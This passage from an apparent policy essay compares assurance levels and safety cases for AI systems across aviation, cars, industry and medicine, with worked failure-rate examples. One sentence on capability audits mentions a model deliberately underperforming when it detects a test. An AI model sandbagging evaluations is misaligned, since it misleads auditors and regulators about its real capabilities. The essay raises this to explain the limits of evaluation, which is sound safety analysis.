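| Accuracy | General test results and known weaknesses | That letters don't leave out drugs or allergies | That answers match the current manual for the right aircraft |
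| Human checks | Very little | That busy doctors notice errors before they sign | That mechanics check the original page before they act |
| Updates | How the developer tests new versions | Which tests it repeats before it accepts one | Which tests it repeats before it accepts one |

A good general score doesn't show that a model is accurate enough for a particular hospital. If the model leaves out an allergy in one letter in 1,000 and a hospital sends 200 letters a day, a patient goes home with a dangerous letter about every five days. The rate could be much higher in a hospital that scans handwritten notes, and only a test on such notes would reveal it.

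Sharing the upstream work would still save a lot of money. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. If 200 suppliers that build on the model split a $1 million audit, each would pay about $5,000, far less than it would pay to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. They still expect each sector to assess its own high-risk settings.

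The EU's Code gives developers a way to pass on some of this information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the transparency chapter keep documentation for every model and share information with the companies that build on it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. An airline supplier would probably need more than this documentation to satisfy EASA's guidance on unused functions.

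A supplier should also record which upstream findings it relies on and ask the developer to tell it when one lapses. Otherwise a hospital could use a product for years based on an audit of an older model.

### Outdated thresholds and unused capabilities

Critics of upstream levels say compute thresholds go out of date. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about five to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to raising it.

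Supporters can answer that the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. The drafters also suggested a quick way for developers to contest the presumption. Brundage and colleagues instead define the category relative to the best models, so that the threshold moves by itself. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out. It would be safer to use compute only to decide which models to examine first, and to base the duties on fixed capabilities.

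The other main objection is that a model can be capable of harm without causing any. For example, a model may be able to write malware but never do so, because its safeguards work or its users don't want any. A strict capability tier could therefore impose heavy costs on a developer whose model harms nobody.

This objection is fair when capability is used as the final measure of risk, but less convincing when it is used as the starting point. The maker of the warehouse door had to assess it without its sensor. A developer should likewise assess a model without its safeguards, then prove how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Under the Code, developers are already expected to compare the risks with safeguards in place against what the model can do when testers try to bring out its full capabilities.

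Capability tests can also understate the risk. Caputo and colleagues note that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because better tools or prompting may later improve the same model's performance. A model might also perform badly on purpose if it detects a test, and auditors only begin to check for this properly at AAL-2. A low score in a short audit is therefore weak evidence that a model belongs in a low tier.

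## The case for safety cases in place of levels

Sector, mission and model levels all require more work from the developer as the level rises. Some safety engineers doubt that the extra work makes systems much safer. They would instead ask the developer to argue that a specific system is safe enough for a specific use, and then have someone else try to refute the argument.

An article in SCSC Newsletter, a publication for safety engineers, distinguishes two uses of levels in industrial safety: to specify how well a safety function must behave, and to label a set of development methods. Critics object to the methods because nobody has measured how much each one lowers the failure rate, but few object to specifying the required behaviour.

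### The missing evidence for prescribed methods

McDermid (2001) asked in *Software Safety* whether there is any evidence that risk varies with level. Suppose a standard requires code reviews at level 2 and adds mathematical proofs at level 3. Unless someone compares how often products built to each level fail, nobody knows how much the proofs reduce failures, if at all.

The US National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a 2001 study that found no discernible difference in the number of remaining faults between aircraft software certified to level A and to level B, the top two levels. Many of the faults were serious. The main extra requirement at level A was testing to a stricter standard of structural coverage. In a survey the report also cites, 59% of respondents said this kind of testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did.

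The committee found a similar problem in computer security. Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4, which took about three years and cost many millions of dollars. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft analysed likely attacks during development and used tools to scan the code for errors. Before anyone had evaluated it, the newer system had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical vulnerabilities.

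Neither comparison is conclusive. Levels A and B differed by only one of 66 objectives at the time, so the study is weak evidence about the much larger step from level D to level C. The Windows comparison came from Microsoft, and one of the committee's members took part in it. But defenders of levels don't have better measurements.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, raised a more basic puzzle. Aviation ties its levels to failure rates, but the objectives are about whether the software is correct. Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures per hour? Rushby's answer uses the probability that the software is "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs:

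P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

More checking lowers the first factor, the chance that the software is imperfect, and testing the whole system supports a low value for the second. Rushby guesses that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. If system testing keeps the second factor to one in 1,000, level A work leaves roughly a one in 10,000 chance of imperfection. These figures are rough, and Rushby concludes only that certification seems to work rather well, although it is "not known exactly how well it works, nor why".

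As of 2011, no passenger aircraft crash had been attributed to software error. Rushby suggests that experienced companies and slow change may explain part of that record. An AI start-up could adopt aviation's objectives without having either advantage. Rushby also traces essentially all flight software failures to wrong requirements rather than programming errors. If the requirements are wrong, a developer can meet every objective for checking code against them and still build a faulty system.

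### How a safety case works

Rushby describes a standard as a generic safety case whose argument nobody wrote down. The committee that writes the standard debates why each test is needed, but publishes only the list of tests. A developer who writes a safety case has to set out the reasoning too, in four steps:

1. State a top claim about the system, for a particular use and setting.
2. Break it into subclaims. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, wants this step to be strictly logical, so that the top claim must be true if all the subclaims are.
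3. Support each of the lowest subclaims with evidence, such as tests, analysis or records from service.
4. Search for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the argument, and deal with each one.

Evidence for a subclaim is strong if it would be likely if the subclaim were true and unlikely if it were false. In an example with invented numbers, Rushby has a correct system pass its tests 98.5% of the time and a faulty one 33% of the time, partly because the testers may be wrong about the right answer. If the developer first confirms that the specification is clear enough to test against, the faulty system's pass rate falls to 13%, so a pass is stronger evidence that the system is correct.

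Rushby argues that all the doubt in a safety case should be in the evidence, not the reasoning. Nobody can estimate the size of a gap in the reasoning, because a developer who knew what was missing would add it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore judge a case by its logic, the probability of its claims, how well it survives challenge, and the risks that remain.

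### A small case for the hospital fall monitor

Suppose the maker's top claim for the fall monitor is that, in the single rooms of one adult ward, a nurse reaches at least nine in ten fallen patients within three minutes.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects at least 99% of falls and sends a call within 30 seconds | 299 staged falls without a miss, in dim rooms and with blankets and wheelchairs | Actors drop quickly, but frail patients may slide slowly off the bed | Stage slow slides too, and compare them with recordings of real falls |
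| At least 99% of calls reach a nurse's handset within 30 seconds | 299 test calls without a failure, across all shifts | The ward's network goes down | The monitor sounds an alarm in the corridor when it loses its connection |
| A nurse arrives within two minutes of at least 95% of the calls received | 59 surprise drills with no late arrivals | Nurses stop hurrying after too many false alarms | Limit false alarms, and repeat the drills after three months |
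| The ward uses the version that the maker tested | The version record | The detector's supplier sends out a retrained model | The monitor rejects updates until the maker has repeated the tests |

The top claim follows from the subclaims because, even if the failures never overlap, at most 1% + 1% + 5% = 7% of patients wait longer than three minutes, and the claim allows 10%. However, each set of tests supports its rate with only 95% confidence.

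The third row shows what a safety case can add. The hospital profile in the earlier layered framework limited how long the monitor could take to call a nurse but had no requirement for when the nurse arrives, so a monitor could pass even on a ward where everyone has learned to ignore its calls.

A safety case depends on a defined operating domain, such as "single rooms of one adult ward". Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate its safety properly without one. A safety case therefore suits a product that drafts discharge letters better than it suits the language model inside that product.

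### Automated vehicles and newer AI

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on a safety case. It has long lists of topics for the safety case to cover, and developers must justify leaving out a required topic they think doesn't apply, but it doesn't tell them which sensors to use or how many miles to drive. It also calls for an independent assessment, and for measurements after launch to detect when a claim no longer holds. Borrowing the lists from prescriptive standards makes sense because a developer can't argue about a hazard it never thought of.

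Governments combine safety cases with other checks. United Nations rules for automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, combine a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, track and road tests, and in-service reporting. The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which could serve as the top claim of a safety case.

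*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to generative AI and AI agents. They argue that traditional cases don't fit these systems because developers discover what a model can do after training it, there may be no agreed right answer to test against, and a supplier may update the model outside the product owner's control. The paper offers reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and patterns for recurring problems.

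One pattern is to compare the system with whatever it replaces when there are no right answers to check it against. The maker of a discharge-letter tool might claim that its letters omit no more allergies than doctors' own letters do. This claim is practical to test, but Lee and colleagues point out that the existing system may never have been certified either. If tired doctors omit many allergies, a tool that does no worse could still be dangerous.

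A developer can also claim that a model can't do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. The claim doesn't require naming a use, which partly answers Khlaaf's objection for the most advanced models. The evidence for it is weak, however, because capability tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A recent safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is the best-known warning against relying on safety cases.

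Its chairman described the failures in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods did not help to write it, and very few of them knew it existed. The manufacturers had not closed off or properly mitigated 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, and the case didn't address the lack of fire suppression in that part of the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

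The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the case, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, but having an outside adviser didn't help. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports the inquiry's explanation that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who advised the US inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, considers this a flaw in the method. In the mailing-list post *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) argued that confirmation bias leads to incorrect safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. A fixed rule that fuel lines near hot pipes need fire protection would have been harder to dismiss.

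Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving operators and maintainers a major role. This advice suits the fall monitor, since a night nurse would probably think of false alarms before an engineer did. Searching for defeaters also directly answers Leveson's objection, but only if the person searching doesn't benefit from finding none.

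Critics of levels have to meet their own standard of proof, and nobody has shown that writing a safety argument lowers the failure rate either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of the method's benefits.

### Comparing, writing and reading the arguments

A buyer can see that level 3 is higher than level 2, but can't easily rank two 80-page arguments. Some researchers propose calculating a score for how much confidence an argument deserves, but according to a NASA report, there is little evidence that any of these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. But levels are less uniform than they look. In the survey cited by the National Research Council, 76% of respondents acknowledged that aviation's approving authorities were inconsistent with one another.

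Small firms would struggle more than large ones to write safety cases. The National Research Council recommended explicit claims backed by a "dependability case", but warned that the approach would probably demand skills in short supply. It also cited an estimate of about 15,000 medical device makers, with a warning that small ones may lack the experience to anticipate safety problems. Templates would help them, but Haddon-Cave lists repetitive, mechanical formats among the failings of military safety cases. A small firm may be better off following a list of tests than filling in a template it doesn't understand.

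Regulators would also have far more to read. The National Research Council's rule of thumb is that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as writing it. Suppose a case takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 to review. To review cases for the 331 AI devices it authorised in 2025, the FDA would need about 20 full-time reviewers, which seems affordable. An authority that received 10,000 cases a year across all sectors would need about 600. Lee and colleagues propose validation tools that would check whether a case is complete and its evidence authentic. These could save many hours, but a reviewer who knows hospitals should still judge whether the staged falls resemble real ones.

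### Levels that grade the argument

A compromise is to keep levels but use them to set how strong the argument must be and who reviews it, while the developer would choose the methods. Levels and safety cases are compatible. In a project for the FAA, NASA researchers wrote out the argument that DO-178C contains or implies, and the car industry's main safety standard already combines integrity levels with a safety case.

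The difficulty is to weaken an argument for a lower level without breaking it. Rushby considers three ways, which work out differently for the fall monitor:

- Dropping a subclaim breaks the logic. Without the claim about nurses' arrival, the rest of the case no longer supports the top claim.
- Accepting weaker evidence keeps the logic intact. If 80% confidence in the detection rate were enough, the maker would need 161 staged falls without a miss instead of 299.
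- Restructuring the argument can remove work. The maker might replace the separate tests of detection, calls and arrivals with one trial that times the whole sequence, although a failure would then be harder to diagnose.

Rushby rejects the first and accepts the other two. On that basis, the three levels of the earlier layered framework might work like this:

| Level | Argument | Strength of evidence | Who searches for defeaters |
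|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A one-page template for the type of product | The maker's ordinary tests | The maker |
| 2 | A case written for the product and its setting | 80% confidence in each critical rate | A separate team in the company, with some users |
| 3 | The same, with a response to every known defeater | 95% confidence in each critical rate | An outside assessor whom the regulator chooses, with some users |

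Combining levels with safety cases is better than using either alone. The maker of a shop camera fills in one page, and regulators can save their reading time for level 3. Developers can use a new test method without waiting for a committee to revise a standard. Sector regulators should still require a few specific tests at the upper levels, because a developer with a persuasive argument may have missed something the industry learned from an accident.

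Under the compromise, two assessors may still disagree about whether a response to a defeater is good enough, and a system that starts at the wrong level will get the wrong review. It is also unproven that a stronger argument means fewer failures. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway describe relying on a standard without collecting data on its effects as an unplanned experiment. A shared incident registry could record each product's level, the evidence behind it and its later failures, so that regulators could eventually answer McDermid's question.

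## Whether levels convert between sectors

If the person detector has reached the top assurance level for cars, a hospital regulator might want to accept that result and spare the maker of the fall monitor a second assessment. The regulator could do so only if the automotive level had a definite meaning in a hospital. A single scale for every sector requires such conversions to work, but defenders of sector-specific levels expect them to fail.

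The scales for industrial plant and for cars are a good test of whether levels convert. The car industry adapted its standard from the industrial one, so these two scales should convert if any do.

### Industrial levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. *AI at work* (2021) explains that several other standards derive from it, including those for machinery. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Concepts and Requirements*, give the failure rates for each.

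| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failing when needed | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Shutting down a chemical process |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Shutting down a chemical process |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Isolating an oil well |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Railway signalling |

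Engineers use the hourly rates for functions that run continuously or act often, and the per-use probabilities in the other column for functions that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown. The two units are not interchangeable. A shutdown that is needed once a year and fails 1% of the time will fail about once a century. If a door sensor also fails 1% of the time and ten people an hour walk through the door, the sensor will fail about every ten hours.

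These rates apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. For software, the developer selects techniques from checklists, such as semi-formal specifications or particular kinds of testing. The hardware, software and development process must all meet the requirements for a SIL before anyone can claim it. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that this is why the standard has levels and not just a reliability target, which would mainly cover hardware.

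Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic rather than random, so the same fault keeps causing failures until someone changes the design. Because the detector is software, even a perfect conversion between two hourly failure rates would reveal little about it.

### Automotive levels

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL), from A up to D. Engineers rate each hazard on three factors:

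- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for life-threatening injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4, and is the probability that the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C1, if people can easily avoid the harm, to C3, if they can hardly avoid it at all.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reproduces the full table for setting an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from ratings of severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The level can be found by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM). ASIL D therefore requires S3, E4 and C3 together. An airbag that inflates for no reason is typically ASIL D, faulty brake lights are B, and the loss of both rear lights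 is A.

For software, the ASIL determines how strongly ISO 26262 recommends each method. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a method can be highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. Aviation's DO-178C instead mostly leaves the choice of method to the developer.

Lohn also gives approximate hourly failure rates, but warns that they simplify the standards. Engineers who convert between the scales usually place ASIL D beside SIL 3, although the rate for ASIL D, about one failure in 100 million hours, seems to place it beside SIL 4. They do this because SIL 4 in practice requires a backup that keeps the system working, and most cars don't have one. *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, from an automation trade association, says that the two industries' levels are not interchangeable because they differ in how engineers derive them, the hardware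 measures they use and the validation they require.

A component's certificate may also not show the level of the whole function. Lohn notes that engineers may split an ASIL D requirement between two independent ASIL B components. A factory that bought only one of them would have half the original protection. The rules for such splits also vary by sector. Quéré and Baufreton (2017), in *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système*, report that aviation standards give guidance on them only at the system level, while the car standard allows them at any level and the nuclear standards don't consider them.

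### Four scales side by side

| Scale | Lowest to highest | What decides the level | Unit of the failure target | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: DAL | E to A | Effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people aboard | Failures per flight hour | Mainly passengers and crew |
| Industry: SIL | 1 to 4 | How much risk the safety function has to remove | Dangerous failures per hour or per use | Workers and people nearby |
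| Cars: ASIL | A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability | Roughly, hardware failures per hour of driving | Occupants and other road users |
| Medical software: IEC 62304 class | A to C | Worst injury that a failure could contribute to | None | Patients, staff and others |

The letters alone could confuse a buyer, since A is the highest level in aviation and the lowest in cars. Medical devices use a separate scale of classes, which varies by country. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the top class as Class III in the United States and Class IV in Canada and South Korea.

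There is still a good argument that the scales convert. Blanquart, Bieber and colleagues (2012), in *Similarities and dissimilarities between safety levels and security levels*, argue that every sector pairs each severity of harm with a maximum acceptable probability. Some sectors emphasise severity and others probability, but this may only be a difference in presentation. If two sectors tolerate the same harm equally often, their levels should be equivalent. The argument appeals to the detector's supplier, who could then get one certificate for several customers. The abstract of *Mapping to IEC 61508 software developed to ISO 26262* gives another reason to want conversions: technology can change too fast for a sector's standard to keep up, so one industry may want to reuse another's work.

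Blanquart and colleagues attach the condition that the limit of acceptable risk must be well defined. Sectors rarely agree on that limit, and even aviation does not have a single one. EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024) explains that the DAL for a given failure condition depends on the type of aircraft, from drones to large airliners, so "catastrophic" doesn't always lead to the same level. EASA also accepts learned components at DAL C but not at the air-traffic level in the same column.

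Other comparisons have found more differences. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a study for the US road safety agency, found that standards define "hazard" differently. *Benchmark study on international functional safety standards*, a French study with partners from the oil, car and rail industries, attributes strong disparities to sectors writing their standards without a common technical reference. According to Quéré and Baufreton, railway standards highly recommend mathematical proofs at the top software level, while aviation standards don't recommend them even at DAL A.

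*A cross-domain comparison of software development assurance standards* (Machrouh, Blanquart and colleagues, 2012) proposed tentative equivalence classes for levels in different sectors. Five years later, Quéré and Baufreton, presenting the work of a group that spanned six sectors, still treated the equivalence of the top levels as an open question. They thought a qualitative comparison was feasible among automation, cars, nuclear power and railways, whose standards all prescribe methods, but left open how to compare those levels with DAL A, the top level in aviation.

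### Equal rates and unequal numbers of accidents

Suppose regulators agreed on one hourly failure rate for airliners and cars. The following calculation uses round, assumed figures for the two fleets and considers one safety function per vehicle.

| | Airliners | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 25,000 | 1 billion |
| Hours of use per vehicle per year | 3,000 | 300 |
| Hours of use for the whole fleet | 75 million | 300 billion |
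| Failures per year at 1 in 100 million hours | 0.75 | 3,000 |
| Failures per year at 1 in 1 billion hours | 0.075 | 300 |

At either rate, cars have 4,000 times as many failures as airliners, so they would need a rate 4,000 times lower to have as few. If each airliner failure killed 150 people and each car failure killed one, the stricter rate would mean about 11 deaths a year in the air and 300 on the road.

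An equal hourly failure rate is fair to individual travellers, because an hour in either vehicle carries the same chance of failure. A government that wants to limit total deaths would instead set a lower rate for the larger fleet. Both aims are reasonable, but they lead to different conversions, and engineers can't make that choice for the public.

Hourly rates also don't measure whether failures happen together. Lohn observes that differences between human operators give some protection against a failure across a whole fleet. A million cars with the same detector don't have that protection, so if the detector can't recognise people holding umbrellas, the failures will happen on the same rainy day.

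### The person detector in four uses

The table below classifies the detector's errors by three rules. The first is the scale used in the product's own sector. The other two are the medical software rule and the automotive rule, each applied to every product, including those it wasn't written for. All the ratings are illustrative.

| Error | Own sector's scale | Medical software rule: worst injury | Automotive rule: severity + exposure + controllability |
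|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes hard for a person who isn't there | ASIL D | C | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so D |
| Car misses a pedestrian | ASIL B | C | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, so B |
| Fall monitor misses a patient | Class C | C | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, so B |
| Rescue drone misses a survivor | DAL E | C | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so C |
| Shop camera misses an intruder | None | A | No injury, so QM |

Braking when no pedestrian is there gets the highest rating because another car is often close behind, and its driver has almost no time to react. Failing to brake for a pedestrian rates lower because the driver can usually still brake. In a driverless car, controllability for that failure would worsen to C3 and its level would rise to C.

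How the fall monitor and the drone's detector rank against each other depends on which sector's rule is used. Under their own sectors' rules, the monitor is at the top of its scale and the detector is at the bottom, because aviation rates risk to the flight, which a missed survivor doesn't affect. The automotive rule ranks the detector above the monitor because the drone flies where people are missing and so often has someone to find, whereas patients are on the floor for very little of the monitor's running time. The medical rule ranks the two equally.

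If sectors' rules rank the same errors differently, that is a more serious obstacle to conversion than different units. A conversion table can match a level on one scale to a higher or lower level on another, but it can't reverse the order of two products, so no table would convert all of the levels correctly.

More factors would not necessarily help. For machinery, IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) uses severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm, much like the automotive rule, but adds the probability of the hazardous event. An analyst who used it to classify a factory version of the detector could get yet another order, because some hazardous events are rare.

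### Harms that the scales leave out

All four scales are mainly about physical harm, and their failure rates are averages. If the detector missed 3% of wheelchair users and 0.7% of everyone else, and wheelchair users were a tenth of the people it encountered, its average miss rate would be 0.93%. That would satisfy a limit of 1%, even though the detector missed wheelchair users more than four times as often as others.

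The scales also give no level to a shop camera that wrongly matches a customer's face to one on a list of banned people, because the error injures nobody. If a regulator counted harm to people's rights, the camera could rank above the rescue drone.

Khlaaf gives an example severity scale for AI in which discriminatory harm that may cause physical or mental injury to several people counts as critical, the same grade as incitement or radicalisation. This helps with the worst cases but leaves out discrimination that deprives people of jobs or money. Rating harm to rights separately would be clearer. Lundteigen and Rausand report that the process sector already has separate levels for protecting assets and the environment.

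Deliberate attacks don't fit the scales either. Blanquart and colleagues argue that safety levels convert, but they are more doubtful about security levels because the chance of an attack depends on the attackers' skill and motives. When they tried to match aviation-style security levels with Common Criteria's evaluation levels, one possible mapping gave the top two security levels the same requirements.

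### Attempts at a bridge

Aviation authorities have tried comparing standards instead of converting levels. In 2019, EASA and the FAA set up a task force to judge whether developers could use other sectors' standards for aircraft software and electronics. EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023) sets out the resulting twenty criteria, which describe what a development process should achieve. Each criterion has a rationale and a list of points to check, and four safety levels determine which points apply.

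A working group would compare a standard with the criteria, record any gaps and propose how to fill them. The authorities could then recognise the standard for use in aviation. This is better than a conversion table because a developer can see what is missing. For example, if a car component had adequate tests but no independent review, its developer could add the review without repeating the tests.

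The task force tried the criteria on ISO 26262. According to EASA's *Webinar Task Force SW&AEH*, the authorities didn't publish the trial report because its only purpose was to validate the criteria. The unpublished report would probably be the most useful evidence on how car and aviation standards compare. The criteria exclude AI and machine learning, which EASA and the FAA thought raised challenges far beyond ordinary development assurance.

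For AI, the broadest attempt is a technical report known as TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It classifies an AI system by its technology and by its use:

- The technology class depends on whether developers can apply existing safety standards. They can do so fully for Class I and partly for Class II. For Class III, the existing techniques aren't enough.
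- The usage level depends on the system's role in safety. There are six levels, from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where the AI isn't part of the safety function and can't interfere with it.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies this scheme to refuelling ships with hydrogen. The AI system estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and predicts where the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the gas is concentrated enough to burn. If it does reach that concentration, a separate, conventional controller shuts everything down. Flehmig and colleagues therefore put the AI at usage level D, which lets developers rely on existing safety measures. They also add checks on the incoming data and a monitor that warns operators if the AI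 behaves unusually.

The company's design is sensible, but level D applies only while the shutdown stays independent of the AI's forecast. If the company later delayed the shutdown because operators trusted the forecast, the AI would become part of the safety function.

The scheme classifies the model separately from its use, which makes it useful for the person detector. The detector's technology class should be the same in all four products because the model is the same. Its usage level would be at or near A1 in the car's braking system, and could be D in the drone if search teams covered every area regardless of the detector's results. ISO/IEC combine the class and usage level into a qualitative overview of relative risk, which doesn't show that a system should be assigned SIL 3 or ASIL C.

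TR 5469 only gives advice, and Flehmig and colleagues note that it leaves gaps without recommendations. ISO and IEC are writing a successor, TS 22440, with requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the series applies to all AI technologies, with details on machine learning. DIN, its German counterpart, says developers are meant to use the requirements together with the safety standards that already apply, so the sectors would keep their own levels. Comments on one draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

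The car industry has its own specification, ISO/PAS 8800. The final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers data, testing and the design of AI systems, and explains how to apply ISO 26262 to them. A chapter on assurance arguments covers the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. A hospital could borrow much of the advice on data, but the specification doesn't link the automotive scale it uses for AI to any other scale.

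### What regulators can share

Regulators don't need to convert levels to avoid a lot of duplicate work.

| Item | Can another sector use it? | What the other sector must check |
|---|---|---|
| Records of training data and model versions | Yes | That its product contains the same version |
| Definitions of terms such as "failure" and "independent" | Yes | That its own rules use them in the same sense |
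| Depth of checking, such as who reviewed the tests and what they could see | Yes | That the reviewers were competent and independent |
| Test results | Partly | That the test conditions match its own |
| Safety level | No | It has to classify the product itself |

Quéré and Baufreton reached a similar view for conventional systems. They didn't expect companies to reuse whole products across sectors on a large scale, but thought companies could share tools, such as those for safety analysis. Depth of checking is easier to share than a safety level because it describes what assessors did and doesn't depend on how much harm a sector tolerates. Even so, Common Criteria's members normally recognise each other's evaluations only up to EAL2 unless they share a profile for the product.

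A two-part study could settle much of the dispute. In the first part, two teams from each of four sectors would independently classify the same 40 systems and decide whether the evidence for each was sufficient. If teams from the same sector agreed much more often than teams from different sectors, this would support keeping the scales separate. If teams from the same sector disagreed as often as teams from different sectors, the problem would be inconsistent assessors, and little would be lost by using a common scale.

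The second part would compare levels with actual failures. If no failures occur in *n* hours, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so checking a rate of one in 100 million hours takes 300 million hours of use without a failure. A million cars driven for 300 hours each would provide those hours in a year, while the assumed airliner fleet would need four years. Researchers could then compare car and industrial components built to supposedly equivalent levels and used in similar conditions, such as the same detector in cars and in factory vehicles. If their failure rates differed by a factor of ten, regulators should stop using the conversion, even if the two standards had closely matching requirements.

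## Whether learned components can reach the upper levels

If no learned component can qualify for the top levels of a tier scheme, the scheme bans learned components there. Aviation has such a ban in practice, because EASA's guidance and the draft ED-324 both stop at level C. The ban may be justified, but keeping a good system out of service can also lead to deaths. Regulators therefore need to know whether better engineering methods could remove the obstacle.

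### How many hours a test needs

Suppose a component fails at random at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*pt*). If testers see no failure, they can rule out any rate that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−*pt*) = 0.05 gives *pt* = ln 20 ≈ 3. Testers therefore need about 3/*p* hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7/*p* hours of testing in total.

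| Aviation's target for | Rate per hour | Failure-free hours | One unit running nonstop | 1,000 units running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor failures | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major failures | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous failures | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic failures | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in the early 1990s. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively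 modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

Aviation limits learned components to Level C, which corresponds to major failures, so the limit is close to the point where testing stops being practical. EASA gives other reasons for the limit, such as the lack of experience with its guidance, but more experience wouldn't shorten the tests.

Test hours count only for the version and conditions tested. Butler and Finelli explain that software failures look random only because the inputs vary. A retrained detector may give different answers to the same inputs, so a developer can't credit it with the old version's hours. With 1,000 cars running nonstop, a developer who updates the detector every month could repeat the 10⁻⁵ test for each version but never finish the 10⁻⁷ test.

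The count of failure-free hours has to restart under new conditions for a similar reason. Suppose a detector runs for 300,000 summer hours without a failure, but fails on average once per 1,000 hours of snow. If it snows during 5% of the winter hours, the winter failure rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, five times the limit that the summer test supported.

Developers can save some time by running a new version on recorded sensor data. This works best for a system used only for detection. If the system also steers, a different steering decision would have changed what the sensors recorded afterwards. Developers must also keep the recordings out of the training data, and someone has to determine the correct outputs for them.

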